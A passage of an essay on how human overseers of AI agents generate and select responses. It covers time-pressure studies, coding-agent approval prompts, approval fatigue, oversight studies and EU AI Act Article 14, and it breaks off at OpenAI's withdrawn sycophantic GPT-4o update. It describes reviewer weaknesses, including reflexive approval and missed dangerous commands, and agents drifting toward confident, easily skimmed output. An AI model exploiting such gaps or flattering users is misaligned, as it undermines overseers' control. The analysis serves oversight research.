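Football players think of fewer options when their time is limited, and other experiments have found that just feeling rushed can have the same effect. *The Hassled Decision Maker* (Mann and Tan, 1993) reports a pilot study and two experiments with 162 university students. Students who felt pressed for time, although they had enough to make the decision, came up with fewer objectives and alternatives and considered fewer consequences.

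The retrieval curve can't explain this, because everyone had enough time. The pressured students must have stopped earlier or searched less effectively. Mann and Tan suggest four possible reasons: stress may disrupt thinking, people may want to settle the matter quickly, they may keep stopping to check the time, or they may resent being rushed.

Believing they are short of time can also reduce the number of explanations police officers think of. Alison, Doran and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of subjective time pressure and individual differences on hypotheses generation*, gave officers a computer-based rape investigation. They told 35 officers that they would have less time than others, and didn't tell the other 41 this. Both groups had the same amount of time, but the officers who believed they had less generated fewer hypotheses about the case.

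The effect depended on the officer's sense of time. Those with a relaxed sense of time, who tend to feel that it is passing more slowly than it really is, kept generating hypotheses despite the warning. Experience made no difference. Pressure also made officers more likely to prioritise their actions at the start of the investigation, but only if they had a relaxed sense of time or high fluid ability, meaning skill at reasoning about new problems. Prioritising early might be a sensible response to a real deadline, so the effects of pressure may not all have been bad.

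Kim, Alison and Christiansen (2020), in *The impact of individual differences on investigative hypothesis generation under time pressure*, used a similar design with 133 Korean detectives and also scored the quality of their hypotheses against criteria set by expert detectives. Detectives who believed they were short of time produced fewer and worse hypotheses. Quality fell least among the most experienced detectives. Experience could protect the quality of a detective's hypotheses but not their number, which would be consistent with the earlier null result for experience.

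Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here that time pressure can remove good ideas as well as surplus ones. But a fall in quality does not prove that the detectives lost their best hypothesis. The detectives were thinking of explanations, while the football players, who lost mainly irrelevant options, were thinking of actions. The tasks also differ in that a player sees the situation at a glance and has faced hundreds like it, while a detective has to piece a case together from incomplete information.

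Stress can also cut a search short without a real or imagined deadline. In an experiment with 101 undergraduates, those put under stress were more likely to answer before considering all the available alternatives, and they scanned them less systematically. How participants scanned the alternatives was related to whether they solved the problem correctly. The alternatives were already available on a computer, so putting every possible response on an overseer's screen would not guarantee that a stressed overseer considers them all.

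### Choosing badly from a full list

Time pressure can also make choices worse when people are given the options and don't have to think of them. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), 99 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs they could learn only by trying them. They had unlimited time for each choice in some rounds and 400 milliseconds in others, where they earned nothing if they were late.

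In the hurried rounds, people earned less per choice. They repeated their previous choice more often, whether or not it had paid well, and avoided options with uncertain payoffs. All four options were always in view, so the generation loss was zero and the whole shortfall was a selection loss. Wu and colleagues consider the repetition a reasonable adaptation, since it takes less thought than working out a new choice. An overseer with a queue of requests might adapt in the same way, by repeating their last answer. But the hurried rounds allowed only 400 milliseconds per choice, barely enough time to press a key, and the effect may not be the same size for someone with half a minute.

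### When a deadline removes good options

Good evidence supports the first of the three claims. Students, police officers and footballers of various ages all produced fewer ideas under time pressure, whether the shortage of time was real or only perceived. The drop varied in size and was small for the people choosing dinner.

The second claim holds in some tasks and not others, probably largely because of the order in which ideas arrive. In a familiar situation where the usual responses are good, people think of the best options early, and a deadline mostly removes poor ones. When the usual response is wrong, or the person has to work out what is going on before thinking of a remedy, the best option is likely to come late. This explanation is inferred from separate studies of which options people think of first and which ones time pressure removes. No single experiment has tested it directly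 by giving the same people the same deadline on familiar and unfamiliar versions of one task.

The third claim has the most mixed support. Time pressure lowered earnings when people had to learn which options paid best. But footballers given ten seconds chose about as well as those with no time limit, and the boys chose better.

A reviewer handling routine requests is more like the footballers, provided the requests really are routine and experience has taught the reviewer good responses. An incident responder facing a failure nobody has seen before is more like the detectives. Both would benefit from knowing whether the time pressure is real. If the system has already stopped doing damage, a responder may have hours to think, and could miss options by not realising it.

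## When is it enough to consider one or two options?

A responder with hours to think does not always need to use them. Searching for another option takes time, the new option may be no better than the first, and a longer list gives a tired person more chances to choose badly. Experienced people may also think of a good response straight away. If so, the parking results are weak evidence about people working in their own field, and telling overseers to list more options could slow them down without improving their decisions. The evidence for this view comes mainly from firefighters, handball players and chess players, so applying it to AI oversight is an extrapolation.

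### How fire commanders decide

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents, expecting to hear that they compared a few options. The commanders reported that they did not compare any. The first study covered more than 30 incidents and 156 decision points, and the commanders made over 80% of the decisions in less than a minute (Klein, 1997, *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*).

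Klein explains this with the recognition-primed decision model. A commander first recognises the type of situation. From that, they know what to expect next, which cues matter and which goals are reasonable, and a typical response comes to mind. In the simplest cases they carry out that response at once. If something doesn't fit, they go back to working out what is happening, often by building a story that explains the facts.

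If they have doubts about the response, they imagine carrying it out in that particular building or street. If they imagine it working, they act. If they see a flaw, they try to fix it, and if they can't, they move on to the next most typical response. They stop at the first response that will work, without looking for a better one.

A reviewer could handle the backup request in the same way. They recognise it as a routine clean-up, which they would typically approve. They then imagine the backups gone and realise that somebody may need them next month, so they have the agent copy the backups elsewhere first. This was the best of the three options, and the reviewer reached it by considering two options without comparing them. The method works only if the reviewer notices the flaw, because a reviewer who imagines the deletion going smoothly will approve it and lose 70 points.

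Klein reports that the model accounted for 50% to 95% of experienced people's decisions in studies of firefighters, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and military planners. Navy officers dealing with possible air attacks compared options less than 5% of the time. Klein (2008) says other researchers independently found that people were not generating and comparing sets of options.

These studies are better evidence of how experts decide than of how well they decide. Klein explains that researchers in this tradition study tasks with no right answer and treat the experts' own strategies as the standard. A generation loss is therefore hard to detect, because an option that no expert thinks of will also be missing from the standard. Most of the methods also rely on people's accounts of their own thinking. Klein acknowledges that poor memory may distort these accounts; for example, a commander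 might have dismissed an alternative in half a second and forgotten it.

### Taking the first option

Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed a simpler rule and tested it on athletes. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, break the rule into three parts. People search for options in order of validity, meaning how likely each is to succeed judging by past experience. They stop after two or three, and they choose the first. (Elsewhere in the same article, the search stops as soon as the person has one feasible option.)

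In an experiment described by Belling and colleagues, Johnson and Raab showed 85 moderately skilled handball players video clips that froze just before the player with the ball acted. Participants named the first action that came to mind, then any others, and finally the one they would choose. They typically thought of two or three options, and the first was usually better than the later ones. Participants who thought of more options tended to make worse final choices. In a follow-up with 69 players, the more skilled players thought of fewer options and chose better.

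This doesn't prove that the extra options caused the worse choices. A player who doesn't recognise a situation may think of more options and also choose badly. The total number of options can also hide opposite effects. In three football experiments by Ward, Ericsson and Williams, which Belling and colleagues also describe, people predicted an opponent's move better when they thought of more relevant options and worse when they thought of more irrelevant ones.

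Del Missier and colleagues offer a way to reconcile "less is more" with the older view that quantity breeds quality. When students in their study listed more options, the best option tended to be better but the average was worse. Supporters of each view had been measuring one of these effects. Extra poor options lead to a worse choice only if the person has trouble telling good options from bad ones.

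### First moves in chess

Chess gives a more independent check, because grandmasters and computers can rate moves the players never considered. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked 16 skilled players to think aloud about four positions, and noted the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had awarded points to only 20 of the 124 legal moves. Klein reports that 41 of the 64 first moves (64%) were among those 20. Picking legal moves at random would give about 16%.

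Random choice is a very weak comparison, since anyone who avoids giving away pieces should do better. The other 23 first moves, more than a third, earned no points. The comparison also counts any playable move as a success, so it does not show how often the first move was the best. Del Missier and colleagues cite the same experiment as an example of experienced people generating options less well than they could have.

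Later studies tested whether players improve on their first move when they have more time. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) found that they do. According to Belling and colleagues, both experts and weaker tournament players chose better moves after deliberating than the first ones they thought of.

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) suggested that this might stop being true for the very best players. They gave 34 chess players 15 seconds to choose a move in each of four positions, then 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four more minutes to keep or change their choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess engine, had scored the moves from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped the players by Elo rating, which is higher for stronger players.

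| Group | Elo rating | Players | Average move quality | Candidate moves listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2,400 or more | 10 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Experts | 2,000 to 2,399 | 14 | 3.26 | 3.04 |
| Advanced players | under 2,000 | 10 | 2.60 | 2.75 |

Across all players, average move quality rose from 3.05 after 15 seconds to 3.36 after the extra time. The experts and advanced players accounted for the improvement, while the masters' quick moves were about as good as their slow ones. This difference would reconcile the study with the one by Moxley and colleagues, whose experts had an average rating of 2,194, well below master level.

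However, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they gained from extra time (p = 0.07). Ten masters and four positions are too few to show that masters gain nothing, and the finding that grandmasters blunder more in faster games suggests that they gain something.

The order of the masters' ideas is better evidence for take-the-first. Their first candidate move was significantly better than their second and third, while the other two groups showed no such pattern. But the masters listed more moves than the other groups, contrary to the researchers' prediction, although this difference was not significant either.

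Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 generally weaker players. The players' first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and they kept the first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. Stronger players again tended to list more moves. Raab and colleagues conclude that quick choices were "not worse" than deliberate ones, but their averages of 2.32 for quick choices and 2.93 for deliberate ones seem to contradict this. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance with 92 players.

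The chess evidence supports trusting a first idea only when the player is very strong, and even very strong players may benefit from checking it. The evidence is less informative about the value of a longer list of options, because players could use the extra minutes to find new moves or to calculate the consequences of moves they had already found.

Expertise can also be narrow. Chess players performed about one standard deviation of skill better on positions from openings they specialised in than on positions from other openings. Someone who has reviewed code changes for years may have much weaker first ideas about an agent that sends payments.

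### What one more option is worth

A simple calculation shows when it is better to stop early. Suppose the values of possible options follow a bell curve, with the average option at 0 and values measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. Each new option is an independent draw from the curve, and the person can always tell which option is best. Each option after the first takes time and effort worth 0.2 standard deviations.

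| Options considered | Expected value of the best | Gain from the last option | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Considering a fourth option adds 0.18 but subtracts 0.2, so a person who has to fix the number in advance should consider three. If considering each option subtracted more than 0.56, it would be best to take the first.

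A person who can judge each option as it arrives does better by setting a standard and stopping at the first option that meets it. With these figures, the best standard is about 0.49, which roughly 31% of options meet. The person considers 3.2 options on average, for an average net value of 0.69, compared with 0.45 for always considering three. They stop after one or two options about half the time. Klein's fire commanders do something close to this, and the result makes stopping at a workable option seem efficient. But the person has to know where to set the standard, which takes experience of how good options usually are.

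The options in the table are independent, but real options are often variations on one idea. If every pair of options has the same correlation ρ, the expected best of n options is:

expected best = √(1 − ρ) × (expected best of n independent options)

Similar options share part of their value. If "reject" is a bad idea, then "reject with a comment" and "reject and ask the agent to try again" are probably bad too, and choosing among them can't make up for that. With ρ = 0.75, the multiplier is 0.5, so the best of five similar options has an expected value of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the best of two independent options. An overseer might therefore gain about as much from one different idea as from four more variations on the first, which matters when an AI system writes the list.

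The other assumptions also affect the expected gain from considering a second option. The next table shows this gain as each assumption changes, before subtracting the cost of considering the option.

| Assumption | Gain from a second option |
|---|---|
| Independent options, judged perfectly | 0.56 |
| Options correlated at 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Judgements correlate only 0.5 with true value | 0.28 |
| First option better by 1 on average, judged perfectly | 0.20 |
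| First option better by 1 on average, judgements correlate 0.5 | −0.10 |

When the best option tends to come first, the second is less likely to be better than the first. If the first is better by one standard deviation on average, the expected gain from considering a second option almost exactly equals the 0.2 deducted for considering it. Poor judgement also reduces the gain, because the person will sometimes pick the worse option.

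The last row combines the two, and a second option then makes the outcome worse even if considering it takes no time or effort. The person too often abandons a good first idea for a weaker one that looks better. This might have happened to the boys in the German football academy, whose final choices were slightly worse than their first ideas. The loss occurs only because the person ignores the order in which the options came to mind. Someone who gave the first idea suitable extra weight would not lose anything by considering a second.

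Assuming a bell curve may also understate the value of searching when a few options are outstanding. If one option in ten were excellent and the rest equally worthless, it would be worth planning to consider five options instead of three, even if considering each one still took effort equivalent to 0.2 standard deviations.

### Which overseers can trust their first idea?

The argument for stopping early is strongest when people's first ideas are good, which takes learning. In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying errors in intuitive judgement, agreed that this learning requires a situation regular enough for its cues to predict what will work, and repeated practice with prompt feedback. Raab and Gigerenzer similarly say that take-the-first suits situations where some options are much more likely to succeed than others and people have learned from feedback which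 ones those are.

A rule that works well in one situation can fail in another that looks similar. *Fast and frugal heuristics in sports* (Bennis and Pachur, 2006) describes how baseball fielders can catch a falling ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. If they use this rule while the ball is still rising, they run too far from where it will land and have to come back. An overseer's habits could fail in the same way when a company replaces an AI agent with a new version that makes different mistakes.

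No study discussed here measured whether AI overseers meet the conditions, but what each role involves gives some indication. Reviewers get the most practice. For routine actions with quick, visible results, such as a code change that passes or fails its tests, an experienced reviewer's first response is probably good enough. But the harm from approving the backup request may not appear for months, and by then somebody else may be dealing with it. A reviewer who rejects a request may never learn whether approving it would have been safe. Reviewers can therefore handle thousands of such requests and become very confident without learning which responses work best.

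If a familiar fault follows a software update, incident responders can undo the update and see within minutes whether the fault is gone. A team that has done this many times resembles Klein's fire commanders. Responders have not had this practice with an unfamiliar failure of an AI agent, so they have less reason to trust their first idea.

Responders may still have good reason to *act* on their first idea. While the customer-service agent is paying refunds into the wrong accounts, every minute spent thinking costs money. If the responder's first idea is to cut off the agent's access to payments, and that is easy to undo, it makes sense to do it at once, even if it is not the best possible response. Once the payments have stopped, taking time to consider other options costs much less, so the responder should start looking for them.

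Deployment gatekeepers are the furthest from meeting the conditions. They make few major release decisions, each new model may differ from the last in important ways, and the consequences can take months to appear. If they hold a model back, they don't see what would have happened if they had released it. A committee might reasonably rely on habit for minor updates to a familiar product, but not for a model with unexpected hacking skills.

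Klein's own account of when to compare options fits the committee well. He recommends comparison when people lack experience, have plenty of time, need to justify the choice to others, must settle conflicts between colleagues' priorities, or need the best option rather than just a workable one. His example is choosing a weapons system from competing bids, which people do by comparing options even in organisations that otherwise rely on experience.

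## Which responses do reviewers of AI actions and outputs consider?

Reviewers of AI actions usually start with a few options, whereas fire commanders and chess players have to think of their own. The agent's software pauses, describes the agent's proposed action and lists the possible replies. Those replies may be the only ones the reviewer considers.

### One request and its four answers

Claude Code is a widely used coding agent made by Anthropic. The documentation that Anthropic had online at the end of October 2026 includes the request a reviewer sees when the agent wants to run a project's tests. It consists of a short description, the exact command, a notice that the command needs approval and four answers:

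| Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Yes | The agent runs the command once |
| Yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command | The agent runs it, and Claude Code saves a rule allowing similar commands in later sessions on the same project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The agent runs it, and a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews later actions instead of the user |
| No | The agent does not run it and, unless the reviewer adds a comment, ends its turn |

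Some requests come with fewer answers. The reviewer can also press Escape to cancel, or press Tab on the plain "Yes" or "No" to open a comment field.

The effect of a comment depends on the answer it accompanies. Suppose the agent asks to delete the old backups, and the reviewer chooses "Yes" and types "copy them somewhere else first". Claude Code runs the command before passing on the comment, so the backups are already gone when the agent receives it. If the reviewer types the same words under "No", the agent receives them as the reason for the refusal and continues working, so it can make the copy first. The reviewer therefore has to know that refusing the request is the way to give the best response.

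Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, interrupts less often. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit files and run commands without asking. It asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Users can set much finer limits, such as access to a single website, but they do this in a configuration file.

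Reviewers of whole plans in Claude Code get different options. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, they can approve the plan and use auto mode, approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Requesting a change is therefore a standard option for someone reviewing a plan, while someone reviewing a single command has to open a comment field to request one.

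### What the buttons leave out

These six responses to the backup request are not among the four answers:

| Response | For the backups | How a Claude Code reviewer could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the action | Copy them elsewhere first | Comment under "No" |
| Ask why | Find out why the agent thinks nobody needs them | Comment under "No" |
| Request a dry run | List the files without deleting any | Comment under "No" |
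| Narrow the permission | Delete from one folder only | Comment under "No", or the separate permission settings |
| Hand it to someone else | Ask whoever runs the database | Outside the prompt |
| Make it possible to undo later | Move the files to a recycle bin | Comment under "No" |

The software doesn't prevent any of these, but the reviewer has to think of them.

Three of the four answers shown on the screen approve the command, and two of those three also reduce the number of requests the reviewer will see later. Users sometimes set even broader rules without being prompted. OpenAI staff report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) that a sizable minority of the company's internal Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since Python can run almost any program, that rule gives the agent far more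 freedom than most single approvals would.

Some reviewers notice that they need responses other than the ones they are offered. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a web-browsing agent, four of 12 participants wanted to be able to propose an alternative when the agent asked them to accept or reject an action. Four wanted to return to the step where the agent had gone wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there. But people who never think of an alternative are unlikely to complain that they can't propose one, so these numbers don't measure how many participants missed a better response.

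### Approval rates and fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic says most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but that reviewing them can become habitual.

Approval rate alone can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the rest are fine. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random would approve 97% and would most likely let all ten dangerous ones through.

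Anthropic also ran a more informative test, using commands known to be dangerous. The website Hyrax reports that people blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People's block rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed the same.

The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the misses, because people were already letting through about 83% of dangerous commands early on. Trębacz and colleagues name lack of expertise as another reason users approve commands they don't fully understand. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions, but the gap between 14% and 89% is too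 large to dismiss on those grounds.

The reviewers presumably had the right answer, "No", in front of them each time, so these misses are not generation losses in the usual sense. Most of the reviewers probably misjudged the command or didn't read it. A reviewer who clicks "Yes" by reflex considers none of the answers, so reviewers can consider fewer answers than the screen lists, as well as more.

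Users reject plans far more often than single commands. Hyrax reports a 39% rejection rate for plans and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual requests. That may be right, but the response options could also contribute. If "keep planning" counts as a rejection, many of these users may have wanted the plan with changes, which the screen made easy to request. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. Giving the same three options to people reviewing commands would show how much of the gap comes from the options.

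Both companies have responded by taking people out of many of these decisions. By late November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor normally started in auto mode. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the Codex reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer automatically approved 713 of them and rejected seven, and only three of the rejections led to a question for the user.

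Users still step in when nobody asks them to. Anthropic figures republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) indicate that people new to Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, even though experienced users also let it run without approval more often. Experienced users may be replacing routine approval with watching for trouble. Users who interrupt get no list of possible responses, so what they do next depends entirely on what they can think of.

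### What studies of reviewers have measured

Three recent studies of people overseeing agents mostly measured whether people notice problems. They also provide some evidence about what people do next.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and reports what it did step by step. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got to the right answer.

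The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and often accepted the rest because the process looked reasonable. They recognised 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. One participant liked the assumptions because they showed what else the agent could have done, so such a list might also help reviewers think of alternatives.

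The researchers then built this list into a full interface and tested it against the original display. Each participant judged two correct and two incorrect answers with each version.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

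The gain in accuracy was from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with either version, and that the gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants were also faster by about 0.65 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower, so this may be a chance result. People who had missed an error were more confident by 0.85 standard deviations, which would give a reviewer less reason to look for another response, though the interval only just excluded zero.

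The second group of researchers studied manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people used websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they may not want, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on another eight by watching recordings. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

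Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the avoidance rates they report were better with oversight in ten tasks, the same in four and worse in two. Some improvements were large. For example, 80% of people overseeing the agent avoided the ticked box, compared with 33% of people working alone.

The improvement came largely from participants ending the task, often when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task avoided the manipulation but left the task undone, much as rejecting the backup request leaves the storage problem unsolved. The study scored only whether participants avoided the manipulation. Because participants were watching a video of the agent, they couldn't redirect it, so the experiment could not show whether they would have found a better response than stopping.

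Interviews after each task suggest that overseeing the agent narrowed what people looked at. One participant said the agent had clicked on an item and "I did not even see other ones". Another wanted the agent to name its "top 3 choices" and let them decide. Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone.

Reviewers have more freedom in real work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one company. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They planned and reviewed a lot but rarely watched the agent work.

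Between them, they used many responses besides yes and no. They added commands to a list of those the agent is not allowed to run, wrote the hardest piece of code themselves, asked the agent to justify a design, had it draw a diagram of its changes, or gave the same task to a second agent to compare the answers. One found that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work, and instead stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

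As with the parking students, some of the 17 people may have thought of only a few of the responses on the pooled list. One developer used the agent's default mode and had barely explored the settings. Another thought they had little control over what the agent did, so they might have dismissed some of their colleagues' responses as impossible.

The developers also used shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to check. They help a reviewer decide whether the work is acceptable, but don't prompt the reviewer to ask what else they could do with it.

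None of these studies counted the options that reviewers considered, so the size of their generation loss remains unknown.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that handing work over to an AI agent makes people less able to supervise it. Nobody can test everything an agent might do before releasing it, so people have to supervise it while it runs. This takes sustained attention, knowledge of the work and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. But people who hand work over get less practice at it, and people who mostly watch become less attentive. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

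They add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers may treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals could make agents produce more of it, and reviewers would have even less to catch their attention. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something researchers have fully observed.

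Their argument is mainly about noticing errors, but it could also apply to thinking of options, though no evidence discussed here tests that. For example, someone who no longer manages backups may forget how easy they are to copy.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust, and that users have to authorise an agent's actions, whereas they only have to judge the documents a search engine returns. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations only help people who are still paying attention, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or an unqualified reviewer. The third is that well-aligned agents will not need oversight. They answer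 that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training agents on the ratings of exhausted reviewers could make matters worse.

The reply about better tools has the best support in the studies above, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved interface made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. The reply about adaptation has weaker support. Performance fell within a session in Anthropic's test, but a night's sleep might reverse that, and the rising interruption rate suggests that users do adapt in some ways. Much of the other evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on the developer interviews, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

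The classifier results also suggest the objection that software may review routine commands better than people do, even if agents remain far from perfect. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend automated checks for anything that does not need human judgement. People would then review fewer but harder requests, for which the best response is less likely to be a plain yes or no.

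### What Article 14 asks for

The EU AI Act's oversight rules will apply to the main group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Coding agents in ordinary use probably fall outside that group, but a company could put a similar approval prompt on a system in that group, such as one that screens job applicants.

Most of the powers in Article 14 have a counterpart in Claude Code's prompt. A person can disregard the agent's proposal by answering "No", override it by answering "No" with a comment, and stop the agent with the Escape key or a plain "No". They can also decide not to use the system by closing it. The clearest exception is the power to reverse an output, because none of the four answers undoes an action the agent has already taken.

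The Article requires that people be able to do these things, which doesn't mean the interface must have a button for each one. The powers it lists are also broad. "Override" covers copying the backups, deleting from one folder and asking for a dry run, but the word doesn't bring any of them to mind. A company might therefore comply while its reviewers still consider only "yes" and "no". Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can at each decision. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect tension between the legal duty and the shortcuts developers use to keep up.

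### Why approval logs cannot reveal generation loss

Companies keep detailed records of what agents do. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company's security team investigates unusual events. With help from an AI agent, the team uses logs to examine the original request, Codex's activity, the approval decisions and the results, which helps it work out whether an event was expected, a mistake or something worse.

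Generation loss depends on the best option the reviewer thought of, which an approval decision doesn't record. Suppose two reviewers reject the backup request, where rejecting is worth 40 and copying first is worth 90. One thought only of approving and rejecting, so the whole loss of 50 is a generation loss. The other thought of copying first but wrongly assumed it would take too long, so the same loss is a selection loss. Both decisions leave the same log entry. An expert could work out from it that each reviewer lost 50, but not whether they needed more ideas or better judgement.

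Comments show a little more, because a reviewer who types "copy them first" must have thought of that option. If a reviewer types nothing, we can't tell how many alternatives they considered. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work. This would measure whether reviewers notice a bad request, but not what else they could have done about it.

To measure generation loss, researchers would have to ask reviewers which responses they had considered and compare the answers with a good list of available responses. They could adapt the method of Tang and colleagues, who had people watch recordings of their own sessions right after each task and explain their reasoning. However, people may forget options they dismissed quickly, or think of new ones because they were asked.

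### The case for two buttons

A simple prompt may still be the best design for most requests. In OpenAI's illustration, 720 actions would have interrupted users. If reading a longer list of answers took three extra seconds each time, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would add 36 minutes. The automatic reviewer rejected only seven of the actions. If those were the only requests where another response was better, users would spend about five minutes of extra reading for each one. That is reasonable if it prevents the loss of a database, but not if it prevents a few wasted searches. Better responses might also exist for some of the approved actions.

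Two buttons are also clear, because a reviewer knows roughly what "Yes" and "No" will do. An extra feature can mislead people, as the comment that arrives after the deletion shows. Longer prompts would probably tire reviewers sooner, although Anthropic's figures relate fatigue to the number of requests, not their length.

The best argument for a short prompt is that the agent can generate the alternative. When OpenAI's automatic reviewer rejects an action, it gives Codex a reason, and Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. A human reviewer might likewise type "somebody may need these" and let the agent suggest making a copy, so the reviewer doesn't have to think of the remedy. This works only if the reviewer notices the problem and states it, and an acceptable alternative may still be much worse than the best one.

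These arguments are strongest for routine commands that are easy to undo. For a permanent deletion, reading the option "copy first" is worth a few seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents could offer several alternatives before consequential steps, which would leave the short prompt for other steps. A smaller change would be to ask reviewers for a reason whenever they choose "No", since in Claude Code a refusal without a reason just ends the agent's turn.

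## Which explanations and actions do AI incident responders consider?

A reviewer knows the agent's proposed action, because the request describes it. An incident responder often starts with only a symptom, such as a run of complaints, and has to work out what might be wrong before they can think of many of the useful actions. Responders can therefore miss a good action because it never occurs to them, or because they never think of the explanation that would have led them to it.

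### From explanation to action

For the customer-service agent that pays refunds into the wrong accounts, at least four explanations would fit:

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|
| An update to the agent's software introduced a fault | Undo the update |
| Fraudsters are tricking the agent into changing account details | Block the fraudsters and stop the agent changing details |
| The customer records are wrong | Restore the records from a backup |
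| Another program alters payments after the agent sends them | Shut down the other program |

A responder who thinks only of the first two may undo the update and block some accounts while the misdirected payments continue. If the records are wrong, even shutting down the agent won't solve the problem, because the staff who take over will pay the same wrong accounts.

We can put this as a probability. Let p be the chance that the responder's explanations include the true one, q the chance that they then think of its remedy, and r the chance that they think of the remedy without the explanation:

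P(remedy considered) = pq + (1 − p)r

No study discussed here measured these numbers for AI incidents. For illustration, suppose p is 0.51, as it was for Gettys's curriculum advisers, q is 0.8 and r is 0.1. The responder then considers the remedy 46% of the time. If the responder became perfect at turning explanations into remedies (q = 1), this would rise to 56%. If they instead received a complete list of the likely explanations (p = 0.91), it would rise to 74%. With these figures, a responder who is short of ideas for actions would gain more from help with the diagnosis than from help with turning explanations into remedies.

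Some actions work without a diagnosis, and for these r is high. For example, cutting off the agent's access to payments would stop its misdirected refunds whichever of the four explanations is correct, although customers would then have to wait for their money.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI acted before it knew the cause of a problem, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company's longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives this timeline:

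| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
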